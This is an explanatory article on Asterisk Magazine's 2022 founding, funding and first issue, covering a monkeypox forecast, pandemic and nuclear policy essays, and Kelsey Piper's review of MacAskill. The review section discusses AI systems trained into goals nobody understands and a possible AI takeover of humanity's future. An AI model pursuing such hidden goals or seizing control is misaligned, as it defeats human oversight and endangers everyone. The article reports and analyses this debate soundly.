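# Asterisk Magazine: Its Founding in 2022 and Its First Issues

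## How Asterisk was founded and what it set out to publish

Asterisk is a quarterly magazine of long essays and interviews about science, technology, economics and large-scale risks, including those from artificial intelligence. Clara Collier has edited it from the start. She announced it in May 2022 and published the first issue, the only one that year, on 21 November. The magazine grew out of the overlapping effective altruism and rationalist communities, and its early issues draw a good deal on both.

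Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Civic Tech Guide's *Effective Ventures Foundation* describes it as both a research field and a practical community. Its members have put money and careers into global health, farm animal welfare and reducing global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI.

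Many effective altruists also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than live now, so slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe that would end that future could outweigh a large good done today. The philosopher William MacAskill made this case in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Kelsey Piper reviewed critically in Asterisk's first issue.

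The rationalist community is the group around the site LessWrong and related blogs. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) traces it to internet forums of the early 2000s and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-educated AI researcher. Its members believed people could overcome the biases psychologists had documented, largely through Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule (Bayes' theorem) as evidence comes in. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) calls effective altruism the sibling of this movement and counts superintelligent AI among its central concerns. Kleske is a harsh critic and Leslie a partly admiring one, so their agreement on these basics makes the account somewhat more credible.

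### From the announcement to the first issue

On 26 May 2022, Collier announced that she was starting a quarterly of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism". Her post, *Introducing Asterisk* (Collier, 2022), appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She was still looking for writers, part-time copy editors and fact checkers, someone to help build the website, and a managing editor, who would be the first full-time hire.

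By August the operation had an address of sorts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes that blog and one of the best-known rationalist authors, told his readers about an "upcoming effective altruist magazine currently headquartered in my spare bedroom". He called Collier a friend and said that he and Piper would both write for the first issue. (Scene Wiki's *Asterisk*, an index of the blog, dates the note to 14 August.)

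Asterisk launched at about the worst time of the year for anything associated with EA. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had become a major EA funder. Its new Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's team announced its resignation the same day, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

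Ten days later the first issue went online. In *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*, Collier (2022) made an insider joke to EA Forum readers, asking whether they were "Sick of FTXcourse?" (a blend of FTX and "discourse") and offering the magazine as a distraction. Print copies were not yet on sale because connecting subscriptions to the printer's system had proved complicated and Collier did not want to delay the launch further. She expected the shop to open within days.

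### The editorial brief

Collier had set out her plans for the magazine in May. She wanted committed effective altruists to find every piece useful or at least interesting, but her intended reader was someone who cares about improving the world and does not routinely read the EA Forum. She expected most articles to deal with the movement's usual causes, but she cared more about showing an "EA-ish" way of thinking than about covering particular topics. By this she meant finding new ideas, taking them seriously and investigating them rigorously while reasoning under uncertainty. One of her examples was a superforecaster (a person whose past predictions rank among the most accurate) explaining in detail how they had reached a prediction.

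The dozen sample questions in the announcement give a better idea of this than the slogans do. Three concern biological threats: how to predict the next pandemic, what to learn from the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes, and how to make protective equipment that people can actually wear. Two are about AI. One is which industries AI would affect first and what economic impact to expect within five and ten years, and the other is what we can learn about artificial intelligence from the evolution of human intelligence. Others are odd in a good way, such as whether the typical American cow leads a life worth living, and why oral rehydration therapy, a simple treatment for dehydration, took until the 1960s to appear. Another is what happened after the 2018 repeal of American net neutrality rules, and why so many people wrongly expected it to end internet freedom. This is probably the most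 characteristic question, because it makes a failed prediction the subject of study.

Collier also said that, at least for the time being, she did not want pure philosophy, "movement evangelism", or "meta-EA and other inside baseball", meaning talk about the movement's own organisations and their health. She said she was turning away the insider material because it lacks broad appeal. The EA Forum already published plenty of it.

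When a reader asked about peer review, in which outside specialists judge a paper before a journal accepts it, Collier answered that Asterisk was a popular magazine, not a scientific journal. She would select the pieces herself and consult coworkers and subject experts where that seemed appropriate, as is ordinary for a magazine. An article's appearance in Asterisk is therefore evidence of one editor's judgment and some fact-checking, and readers who want more assurance have to evaluate the argument themselves.

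Another reader warned that most EA biosecurity researchers would not want a public discussion of less familiar pathogens, which one of the sample questions invited. Collier replied that she had consulted several people in the field and thought it possible to discuss which natural pandemics to prepare for without giving bad actors usable ideas, though it required caution.

Collier liked the name Asterisk for its associations with risk, with stars and "a bigger, stranger future", and with pedantry. The mindset she hoped to show included the urge to check claims further than most people would, and an asterisk directs readers to a footnote. One commenter on the announcement instead associated the name with the asterisk beside a doubtful sports record.

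### The "Note to the Reader"

The first issue opens with an unsigned statement of purpose from the editors of Asterisk. Most of its force comes from a complaint about the COVID-19 pandemic, when, they write, journalists and health officials simplified the facts according to how they wanted the public to act. The editors call the results "noble lies that for the most part didn't work" and give three cases:

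- Some officials said early on that masks were ineffective, in order to save masks for health workers, and the result was lasting distrust of masks.
- The US Food and Drug Administration warned people off the drug ivermectin by calling it horse paste, when it could have said that the favourable studies were small, weak and sometimes fraudulent.
- For a while nobody collected data on infections after vaccination, for fear that people would then refuse the vaccine.

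Only the first of these is strictly a lie. The second offers ridicule instead of an explanation, and the third is a decision not to find something out. In all three, the speaker doesn't trust the audience with the real reasons, which is what the editors are criticizing. Their claim about consequences is weaker. Distrust of masks had other possible sources, such as political loyalty, and the editors give the causal link only half a sentence. It may well be right, but the case for candour doesn't depend on it, because people who learn that an official misled them for their own good have a reason to discount what the official says next.

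In response, the editors promise to trust their readers, to be honest about what they do not know, and never to leave a reader confused about why a writer reached a conclusion. They also promise that articles will be "specific enough to sometimes make mistakes" and that they will admit those mistakes. This last promise is the best one because it accepts the risk of being shown wrong. A writer who gives a number and a date takes that risk, unlike one who says only that a disease "may continue to spread". Readers can check any article for open reasoning, but they can test the promise to admit errors only after a writer has made one.

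The editors add that an Asterisk article "won't tell you what to think". This is harder to take at face value, because the same issue carried a review that argued against a book's central case, and the note itself is full of opinions. It would be fairer to say that the writers show enough of their reasoning for a reader to disagree with them.

The editors wrote in their note that "artificial intelligence is going to change everything" and that they were therefore obsessed with it, and with everything else too. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days later, so they weren't following a fashion. Although the editors promised probabilistic thinking, they gave no probability or date for this claim, and they said later in the note that neither they nor anyone else knows what will happen next. They also wrote that the next century will be "impossibly cool or unimaginably catastrophic", which leaves out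 a middling one. They seem to have meant that they were sure AI would matter but unsure which way it would go. But the claim that AI will change everything is also a forecast, and they gave no argument for it.

### Money and independence

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, paid for the launch. It recommended a grant of $730,000 "to incubate and launch Asterisk". Open Philanthropy (2023), which announced a second grant of $937,231, dates the first to January 2022, four months before Collier said anything in public. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) puts the second grant in April 2023, so the first probably had to last about fifteen months. It also lists a third grant, of $1,134,769, in May 2024, which brings the total to $2,802,000. Whether anyone else gave money in 2022 is unknown.

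The magazine was not yet its own legal entity. Collier wrote in May 2022 that its fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that handles money and employment for a project that is not yet a charity. Open Philanthropy's records list a different recipient, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, but the two names are related. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support* gives "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the foundation's former name.

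Collier nonetheless called Asterisk "an independent organization" with full editorial oversight. Its independence was somewhat overstated, since the sponsor managed her salary and benefits, but there is some evidence of editorial control. MacAskill, whose book Piper sharply criticized in the first issue, was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British arm until September 2023, according to EA Forum's *Effective Ventures*. A magazine controlled by its host would not have launched with that review.

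The host had troubles of its own. Effective Ventures had received FTX money in 2022, and Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, reported that its British and American arms had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount. A summary by the EA Forum Team adds that the group planned to turn its projects into separate legal entities within one to two years. By May 2024 Asterisk had one, a nonprofit called Obelus, Inc. (An obelus is the dagger sign, †, which traditionally marks the next footnote after the asterisk.)

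According to its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, Obelus received $1,241,829 in contributions and $12,501 from selling printed copies of the magazine, so sales made up about 1% of its revenue. Donors' names are withheld from the return, but Open Philanthropy's grant that year would account for about 91% of the contributions if Obelus recorded all of it in 2024. Obelus spent $542,823, including about $111,000 on writers and illustrators, and ended the year with net assets of $724,900. Its two employees were Collier and the managing editor, Jacob Eaton. Its board had one voting member, who was not independent, and Collier is the only director listed on the return.

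No funder has a board seat from which to overrule the editor, and the reserve would let her displease one for a while. But nobody else on the board can overrule her either, and a magazine that gets nearly all its money from one source has a reason to care what that source thinks. Even if a funder gives no orders, an editor can guess what would put a renewal at risk. Asterisk's editors acknowledged a similar concern in 2025, when they sought money for an AI blogging fellowship on the funding site Manifund. They wrote that Open Philanthropy was still their main funder, and that they wanted other donors so that they would not be too closely associated with any one organisation or perspective, especially on AI.

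The magazine's backers saw it as a way to build a community. Open Philanthropy listed the first grant under growing the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risk. Good Ventures, a foundation that also lists the grant, puts it under growing "the EA community". Collier had ruled out movement evangelism, but the two aims are compatible if the magazine could attract people with good articles without asking them to join anything, which may have been the plan from the start.

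As of December 2026, Asterisk's About page lists its funding sources as donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The editors say they have full editorial independence and that they disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder.

### From an EA journal to a Bay Area magazine

On the same page, the editors now call Asterisk "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area", using the term for a small periodical that depends more on its taste than on its sales. They boast of having published both Aella, a writer and sex researcher, and the demographer Lyman Stone. They also mention an essay on Bay Area cults and another on a pro-housing movement for Africa, but they don't mention effective altruism.

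The FTX scandal may have played a part in the magazine dropping the effective altruism label, but the timing does not clearly point to a retreat. The "Note to the Reader" never mentions effective altruism, and Collier's launch post of November 2022 already described the magazine only as "clear writing and clear thinking about things that matter". Manifund's *Asterisk Magazine* includes the same phrase, along with most of the 2022 slogan in favour of Bayes' theorem and against lazy metaphors. Since Collier had aimed at outsiders from the first announcement, dropping the label was a natural step with or without the scandal. In 2024 its funder, Open Philanthropy, still described a journal about "topics related to effective altruism, among others", while Obelus told the tax authorities that it covered science, economics, politics, culture and much else.

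The staff has changed as well. Collier remains editor in chief, with Angela Chen as managing editor and Nadia Asparouhova as publisher. Sarah Gephart of the studio MGMT handles design, and Daniel G. Siegel handles the website. The print issues now have themes (the one for winter 2027 is "Secrets"), and a blog, Dagger, publishes shorter and timelier pieces. Asterisk's guide for contributors rules out news articles, trend reports and pitches that contain AI-generated text. The magazine seeks essays in which the writer had a very specific question and shows how they answered it, which closely matches the aims Collier announced in May 2022.

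## Forecasting and global priorities in the first issue

The first issue contains ten pieces besides the editors' note. Asterisk's *Inaugural Issue* lists one forecast, one book review, two interviews, five essays and a short story:

- Forecast: Jared Leibowich, "Modeling the End of Monkeypox"
- Review: Kelsey Piper on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*
- Interviews: Christopher Leslie Brown, "Making Sense of Moral Change", and Kevin Esvelt, "How to Prevent the Next Pandemic"
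- Essays: Stuart Ritchie, "Rebuilding After the Replication Crisis"; Dietrich Vollrath, "Why Isn't the Whole World Rich?"; Scott Alexander, "Is Wine Fake?"; Karson Elmgren, "China's Silicon Future"; and Fred Kaplan, "The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation"
- Fiction: Xander Balwit, "They May as Well Grow on Trees"

Piper and Alexander were well known in the effective altruism movement. Five others had made their careers outside it: Brown is a historian, Vollrath an economist, Ritchie a psychologist and science writer, Esvelt a biologist at MIT, and Kaplan a columnist at *Slate*. Leibowich, Elmgren and Balwit are harder to classify. Outside academics and journalists still wrote about half the issue, a high share for a magazine with roots in the movement.

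### Leibowich's monkeypox forecast

Leibowich's piece comes closest to what Collier had asked for in May, a superforecaster explaining how they reached a prediction. He took up forecasting early in the COVID-19 pandemic on Good Judgment Open, a public platform founded by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting skill. His subject was monkeypox, a milder relative of smallpox that in 2022 spread widely in Europe and America for the first time, mostly among men who have sex with men. (The World Health Organization, or WHO, renamed it mpox a week after the issue appeared.)

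Writing in Asterisk (2022), he asked how many confirmed cases the United States would have by 1 January 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He first answered in early August, in four steps:

1. Confirmed cases had gone from 563 on 3 July to 6,599 on 3 August, an 11.7-fold rise. He ignored June because he thought officials had missed too many cases.
2. He expected public awareness to slow the spread a little, so he rounded the growth down to tenfold a month. That gave about 66,000 cases by 3 September.
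3. He guessed that exponential growth would end in late August, and cut the figure to 50,000.
4. He assumed that new cases would then fall about as fast as they had risen. In that case half of all cases come before the peak, so he doubled 50,000 to get 100,000.

By 9 September the country had only about 21,500 confirmed cases, and the weekly number of new ones was starting to fall. Leibowich still doubled the total at the peak, but he changed the peak he used. New cases had been flat for about three weeks, so he took the middle of that period, 14 August, as the peak. The total was then 13,500. Doubling that gave 27,000, and he added 3,000 for a slow tail of infections to reach 30,000.

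The September forecast was off by less than 1%, while the August one was more than three times too high. The CDC's *2022 U.S. Map & Case Count* (2022) put the total at 29,792 on 28 December, and the CDC's next weekly count (2023) put it at 29,913 on 4 January. The CDC labels its figure "total cases", not confirmed cases, so the September forecast may be slightly less accurate than it looks.

The September forecast was also easier to make. About 21,500 of the cases had already happened, so Leibowich was predicting only another 8,500. Roughly 8,300 followed, or about 7,000 if one starts from the CDC's later, higher count for 9 September. The forecast was very good by either count, but by then he could look up when the outbreak had peaked, whereas in August he had to guess. His success is evidence that the doubling rule worked for this outbreak, but not that he or anyone else could have predicted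 the turning point.

### What went wrong in August

Leibowich blames the first error mainly on COVID-19, which had left him expecting outbreaks to become pandemics. He had underestimated how quickly the men most at risk would change their behaviour. In late July the WHO advised them to have fewer partners, and many organisers suspended sex parties. He thinks decades of dealing with HIV had made these men far better at managing this kind of risk than the general public. He also says he gave too little weight to vaccination, which sped up after regulators allowed a method that used a fifth of the normal dose.

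The behavioural explanation fits the dates better than the vaccine one. Daily cases peaked between 6 and 10 August, depending on the version of the data, and the smaller dose was introduced only in early August. Because people get sick and are tested some time after infection, the smaller dose came too late to cause the peak, though it may have steepened the decline. A third possibility is that fewer men with many partners were left to infect. Leibowich had noted at the outset that spread through sex between men limited the total number of cases, but he never estimated that limit or used it in his calculations.

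He also complains, with reason, about poor data, but better data would not have fixed his forecast. By October the CDC had revised its counts to 1,219 for 3 July and 9,933 for 3 August, an 8.1-fold rise. Another month at that rate gives about 81,000 cases, slightly more than the 77,000 from the original figures before rounding. The forecast was wrong because he assumed that rapid growth would continue for most of another month, when new cases were in fact about to peak.

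In explaining the early August forecast, Leibowich says that exponential growth in Europe seemed to end in mid-August, which he could not have known at the time. Some of the reasoning must therefore be a later reconstruction. This is a common problem when people explain forecasts after the fact, and a dated note from August would have prevented it.

### Single numbers and published probabilities

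The editors had promised probabilistic thinking, but both forecasts in the piece are single numbers without a range or probability. Leibowich says he had "low confidence" that cases would fall as fast as they rose, but he doesn't say how low. If in August he gave a total under 40,000 a 20% chance, the outcome was only mildly surprising, but if he gave it 1%, he was badly overconfident. Readers can measure how far off he was, but they can't tell how well he judged his own uncertainty.

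This is a strange omission for someone who learned on Good Judgment Open, where forecasters spread probabilities over possible answers. A question there about nearly the same quantity, *How many total confirmed cases of monkeypox will be reported* (Good Judgment Open, 2022), offered nine ranges, from fewer than 25,000 US cases to more than 130,000. It resolved to the range from 25,000 to 40,000, using data through 18 November. Asterisk published Leibowich's article on 21 November. By then his September forecast was two months old and the outbreak was mostly over, so the article was useful as a lesson in method but hardly as a warning. He did keep the editors' promise to admit mistakes, although this was easier because he already had the correction.

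Others published probabilistic forecasts of the same outbreak. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022*, collected 686 predictions over six days in May on Metaculus, another forecasting platform. The combined forecast gave a 56% chance of 10 to 100 US cases by 1 July, a 37% chance of between 100 and 1,000, and a 3% chance of 1,000 or more. By the count Leibowich used, the country had 563 cases two days after that deadline, which was higher than the forecasters thought most likely but within the range they gave a 37% chance. The forecast looks much worse against the CDC's revised count of 1,219, which falls in the range they gave only a 3% chance.

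McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) evaluated 1,275 forecasts by 442 people on six questions in a follow-up covering May to July, *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*. Individuals usually guessed too low, and the value they thought most likely tended to follow the latest reported count. The combined forecast still beat three simple statistical models at two to eight weeks ahead. One model assumed a constant doubling time, which is close to what Leibowich did in August before he started trimming. At one week ahead, a model that carried the last count forward did better than the crowd. Six questions about one outbreak is a small sample. Some of the crowd's advantage may also have been accidental, because Metaculus took several answers on a logarithmic scale, which stretched forecasts towards high numbers, perhaps further than people intended.

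Leibowich's August error looks fairly ordinary, since at least one other group of forecasters was erring in the same direction. Swift Centre's *Monkeypox outlook* (2022) reports that in June its panel forecast around 45,000 infections worldwide for the year, with an 80% interval from 13,500 to 525,000. In August the panel raised its median to 392,500, and its central scenario had American cases growing into 2023. These figures include undetected infections, so nobody can score them exactly. But McAndrew and colleagues put the confirmed total for the whole outbreak at about 87,000 as of their 2024 paper, so the August median would require more than three undetected infections for every confirmed one. The June figure may well have been better. Forecasters guessed low while the outbreak was taking off and high when it was about to decline, as one would expect of people who extend the recent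 trend.

Despite its faults, his article let readers check its claims in a way that the issue's interviews and essays did not. He gave a date when his forecast could be tested, and he showed enough of his reasoning for readers to trace the failure to one step, the timing of the peak, while the doubling rule held up. Someone who argues for a policy in an interview can be wrong for years without anyone being able to show it.

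### Esvelt on preventing pandemics

In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt gives a probability, but events won't test it any time soon. He criticises research programmes, some funded by the US government, that search nature for viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The government's rationale was that this would help scientists prepare vaccines and antiviral drugs. Esvelt thinks it does far more harm than good, and he bases his case on a short calculation.

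Three or four pandemics a century kill a million people or more. Nature probably holds at least a hundred times as many viruses that could do the same, most of which will never reach a human. So finding one of them and keeping it away from people perfectly prevents about a hundredth of a pandemic. But if publishing the discovery creates a 1% chance each year that somebody will make and release the virus, that adds up to one expected pandemic over a century, a hundred times the benefit. When the interviewer asked if 1% was his real estimate, Esvelt gave a range of 0.5% to 3% a year.

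A 1% annual risk gives a 63% chance of at least one release in a century, not a certainty, but that hardly affects the argument. The two sides of the calculation balance at an annual risk of about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the lowest figure in Esvelt's range. A defender of the research therefore has to argue that Esvelt overestimates the risk at least fiftyfold, or that the research has benefits he has left out. Esvelt said he could not think of any. The interviewer didn't argue the other side in detail, so readers got the government's view only from Esvelt's summary.

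His evidence for the range is thin, as he more or less concedes. He knows of only one person in history who would definitely have released such a virus given the knowledge: Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Ten years without a release would not settle the matter either, because the chance of that is still 90% if the annual risk is 1%.

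Esvelt first proposes ways to gain time. He would make researchers and their institutions liable if their work led to a catastrophe (he suggests a threshold of 10 million deaths) and require them to insure against it, so that the cost of dangerous research would reflect its risk. More radically, he wants a treaty, modeled on nuclear test bans, against experiments that establish whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He would also require all companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. The leading companies already do this voluntarily, but they say they account for only about 80% of the market.

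He expects all these barriers to fail eventually, so he also wants early-warning systems, protective equipment for the workers who keep food, water and power flowing, and germicidal lighting in buildings. Vaccines play little part in the plan because he thinks a deliberate release would spread too fast for them to help. His best practical argument is that lighting that cut ordinary infections could be worth buying even if no pandemic came, since by his figure infectious illness costs American employers $300 billion a year in lost productivity. This matters because he doesn't believe governments will spend much on preparedness for its own sake.

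The interview was an early test of Collier's assurance in May that Asterisk could discuss pandemics without helping anyone cause one. She was answering a reader, JasperGeh, who had warned of "infohazards", information that is dangerous because of what somebody might do with it.

In the interview, Esvelt did not answer the sample question behind that warning, which was whether plausible pandemic pathogens exist beyond flu, pox and coronaviruses. He named no new candidates and argued that nobody should look for them, a stricter position than the reader's. He did discuss in general terms how an attacker might behave, and acknowledged that some people would call even that an infohazard. He defended this by saying that anyone skilled enough to carry out such an attack would already have thought of it. That is reasonable for obvious ideas, but the speaker and the editor have to decide what is obvious,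 and they cannot easily retract what they have published if they are wrong.

### Kaplan on the size of the nuclear arsenal

In *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, Kaplan asks how many nuclear weapons the United States needs and what it needs them for. He argues that hardly anyone in government has asked this in more than sixty years. The 1960 war plan called for launching the whole arsenal, 3,423 weapons, at 1,043 targets in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. The planners expected it to kill 275 million people. The United States would have struck first, in response to a non-nuclear invasion of its allies.

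Much of the essay explains how the number of warheads grew. Planners at Strategic Air Command, the branch of the Air Force that controlled nuclear operations, listed every plausible target and set a minimum probability of destroying each one. If one warhead has a 75% chance of destroying a target, two have a 94% chance (1 − 0.25²), so raising the minimum from 75% to 90% doubles the number of warheads needed. The Soviets built more weapons in reply, which gave the planners more targets.

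The results could be absurd. The planners aimed 69 warheads at a single missile-defence site near Moscow because it held 68 interceptors and they wanted to be sure one warhead got through. American inspectors later found that the system didn't work.

In 1989 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, sent a civilian analyst named Franklin Miller to review the plan. Miller's team learned that the planners took however many weapons they had and assigned them to targets, without working out how many the mission required. The review found that the arsenal could shrink from roughly 12,000 weapons to 5,888 without changing the plan's aims, and after the Soviet collapse the figure fell to about 2,200. A later review under Barack Obama concluded that the limit of 1,550 in a new treaty with Russia could safely drop to 1,000. Obama wouldn't make the cut unless Russia did the same, and it never happened.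 Kaplan puts the cost of the current programme to replace missiles, bombers and submarines at $2 trillion over thirty years.

The 1989 review is his best evidence, because it applied the military's own goals and still found half the weapons unnecessary. He is less convincing on how many are needed today. He suggests only that the country probably needs more than a few dozen and doubts that it needs many more. In support he says that about half a dozen Chinese bombs deterred the Soviet Union in the 1960s and that a handful of North Korean ones have deterred American presidents, but both claims are guesses about why leaders held back. He responds to the argument that the United States must now deter Russia and China at once by saying that U.S. war plans always allowed for more than one enemy and that China had about a tenth as many weapons.

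Readers can check the older history against the declassified memos in his footnotes, but for the two reviews he relies almost entirely on his own interviews. He closes by calling for public hearings and debates, held by citizens if Congress won't hold them, and that proposal suits the problem of checking his account quite well.

Collier's launch post described every piece in the issue except this one. In a comment on the post, Stephen Clare called the essay "amazing" and read it as a case of public choice, the theory that officials and agencies pursue their own interests like everyone else. The rivalry between the armed services supports his reading. In the late 1950s, when the Air Force controlled the arsenal and the Navy wanted a share of the budget, Navy analysts argued that 640 missiles on submarines were enough to deter the Soviets. The Navy dropped the argument once it had missiles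 accurate enough to hit military targets.

### The other pieces

Brown's interview is about the movement to abolish slavery, the idea of moral progress, and the difficulty of saying what would have happened if history had gone differently. Researchers had found that many published results did not hold up when others repeated the studies, and Ritchie asks whether the decade of reform since then has made science more reliable. Collier had put almost the same question on her list in May. Vollrath explains what economists do and do not know about why some countries became rich while others stayed poor.

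Alexander asks how much of what enthusiasts admire in wine is imagined. The topic suits the magazine because it involves checking whether experts can do what they claim, though it has little to do with effective altruism's usual causes. Balwit's short story is set in a future in which genetic engineering has radically changed the animals people eat.

Pieces like these probably helped Asterisk reach the outsiders Collier wanted as readers. In a January 2023 comment on Collier's original EA Forum announcement, a reader named Erin Braid wrote about ordering copies for parents and parents-in-law, who were curious newspaper subscribers but "not super technical or super online".

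## What the first issue said about AI

None of the ten pieces in the first issue was about artificial intelligence alone, though the editors said they were obsessed with it. Two of the sample questions Collier listed in May were about AI, but neither became an article. AI came up in Kelsey Piper's review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and in Karson Elmgren's essay on Chinese computer chips.

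The review matters more for the debate about AI risk. Piper and MacAskill both expected AI to transform the world, perhaps within their lifetimes, but disagreed about how it was likely to go wrong.

### Piper's argument, premise by premise

In her review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, published under the same title, Piper accepts his premise that trillions of people may live after us, that their lives matter, and that we should secure and shape their future if we can. She sees little disagreement about this among effective altruists. Those who work on clean water or cash transfers usually tell her that future people count, but that nobody can predictably improve the far future.

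Piper thinks we can, though not in the ways MacAskill proposes. She starts with charities, where good intentions and clever plans often fail. PlayPumps, meant to let children pump water while they played, broke down easily and got little useful work out of the children. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has tried for more than a decade to measure how cost-effective deworming medicine is, and has narrowed its uncertainty only a little. If it is that hard to measure what a medicine does for children alive today, claims about the next thousand years need very good support.

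MacAskill's evidence is mostly cases in which people changed the distant future. The abolitionists helped end slavery, and Confucianism beat rival Chinese philosophies and then lasted about two thousand years. Piper objects that such cases show only that lasting change is possible. To judge the odds, we would also need to know how many people tried and failed, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but drifted from their values.

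She also doubts that the successes lasted long enough to support his argument. MacAskill judges an action's effect on the future by its size, how long it lasts, and how much it depended on the action, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of the book. Abolition does very well on size, and well on dependence if MacAskill is right that economic change alone would not have ended slavery. But Piper thinks slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without the abolitionists, while MacAskill's case rests mostly on effects that last for millennia. He gives little weight to faster economic growth because the economy will eventually reach the same physical limits either way. By that standard, abolition is a longtermist achievement only if nobody else would have ended slavery later. Piper calls it an astonishing humanitarian triumph, justified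 mostly by what it did for enslaved people and their children and grandchildren.

AI could make a change in values last much longer. Scott Alexander explains value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values, in his own *Book Review* of MacAskill. Before the delegates signed the US Constitution, a slightly better speech might have got rid of the Senate, but today almost nobody expects to change such things. If people build superintelligent machines that steer civilisation by today's values, those values could become even harder to change. Piper thinks there is little longtermist case for changing people's values without lock-in, and she complains that the book mentions the connection only briefly.

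The case also depends on people being able to choose which values are locked in. MacAskill thinks they probably can, and he worries that they will give AI systems the narrow values of the twenty-first century. In a footnote, he puts the chance of losing control of the future to AI this century at around 3%. Piper says most longtermists are much more pessimistic. In their view, current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody programmed in or understands, and this will become more dangerous as the systems grow more powerful.

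What a longtermist should do depends on which of these expectations is right:

- If people will probably control advanced AI, the values they give it matter enormously, and improving those values is urgent. This is MacAskill's position.
- If people will probably fail to control it, better human values won't help much, because the AI won't share them. The priority is to make sure that humanity has a future at all. This is Piper's position.
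- If AI is unlikely to transform the world, a longtermist should probably work on other threats to human survival.

### How much depends on the 3%

That one estimate matters a great deal. Suppose a research programme could remove a tenth of the risk of losing control. It would remove 0.3 percentage points if the risk is 3%, and 3 points if the risk is 30% (a figure chosen only for illustration). Suppose also that work on values is useful only if people keep control, which has a 97% chance in the first case and 70% in the second. Going from 3% to 30% then multiplies the research's value relative to work on values by about fourteen (10 × 97/70).

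This supports Piper's claim that the estimate has major practical consequences. But it doesn't make work on values worthless, since a 70% chance that values will matter is still large. Piper therefore goes too far when she writes that improving values "isn't a longtermist priority" for people who expect a failure of control. To justify that conclusion, she also needs to show that work on survival is more likely to succeed.

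She does argue for this. People can invent better protective equipment, monitor wastewater for new diseases and oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and they can tell whether they are making progress. They can also persuade others to care about factory farming, but it is very hard to tell whether such a change will improve the distant future. This is a good argument, and it would favour work on survival even at MacAskill's 3%, which is not a small chance of losing everything. But her concrete examples come from pandemics and nuclear weapons. She says that the problems with AI are unclear and the solutions deeply technical, so her argument is weakest for AI, the risk on which she and MacAskill disagree most.

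MacAskill and Piper may also disagree about what losing control of AI would mean. According to Alexander, MacAskill treats AI separately from extinction because the AI would still exist after a takeover. Piper writes of an irrecoverable mistake after which we "all die". Someone who thinks a machine civilisation could have value has less to fear from a takeover than someone who thinks it would have none, even if they assign a takeover the same probability.

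The review is convincing as criticism of the book. MacAskill's case for changing values depends heavily on a prediction about AI, and a newcomer could finish the book without noticing. The review supports Piper's own prediction much less well. She describes what she thinks is wrong with AI training in a few sentences, without an experiment or an example, and she cites no survey of what longtermists believe. Her description could be right, but the review gives a doubtful reader little reason to accept it. She also gives no probability of her own, although one of her main complaints is that MacAskill shows that things are possible without estimating how likely they are.

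### Replies to the review

Piper posted excerpts on the EA Forum the day the issue came out, including her statement that humanity is "likely" to make a fatal mistake (Piper, 2022). She gave no probability. A reader, WilliamKiely, asked whether "likely" meant more than 50%, and whether she would put the chance of extinction from AI within a hundred years that high. He added that she need not share the figure publicly. He was right to ask, because "likely" could mean 55% or 95%.

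Another reader, Corentin Biteau, welcomed the review as a reminder to be humble after the collapse of FTX, which he took as evidence that people are bad at predicting even the near future. He also worried that longtermists assume industrial society can last for millennia even though it runs on finite materials and energy. The New Republic makes the same objection much more forcefully, citing an estimate by the geologist Simon Michaux that moving away from fossil fuels would take 940 million tons of nickel, about 400 years of mining at current capacity.

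This objection is a bigger problem for MacAskill's vast future than for Piper's argument, because she is mainly concerned with the next hundred years. MacAskill did consider scarcity to some extent. Alexander reports that MacAskill wants to leave the remaining easily mined coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a catastrophe could use it to industrialise again.

The critics agree that the book's advice is disappointing. Piper mentions voting, being a "moral weirdo" and taking up a career in effective altruism, and she sees no clear link between these and the great historical changes in the book's first half. Alexander makes his own suggestion, which is to oppose octopus farming now, before the industry is large enough to defend itself. The New Republic calls the advice on values platitudes, but its review also mentions some specific recommendations, including the Johns Hopkins Center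 for Health Security and organisations that develop reliable protective equipment. Piper gives such equipment as an example of useful work, so on pandemics she and MacAskill are closer than her summary of his advice suggests.

### What the review shows about independence

The magazine's fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a charity MacAskill had helped found. He became its president in 2012, according to The New Republic, and in 2018 he announced the Forethought Foundation, a longtermist research group within the centre. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, Asterisk's main funder, gave the centre $7.5 million for research on humanity's long-run future.

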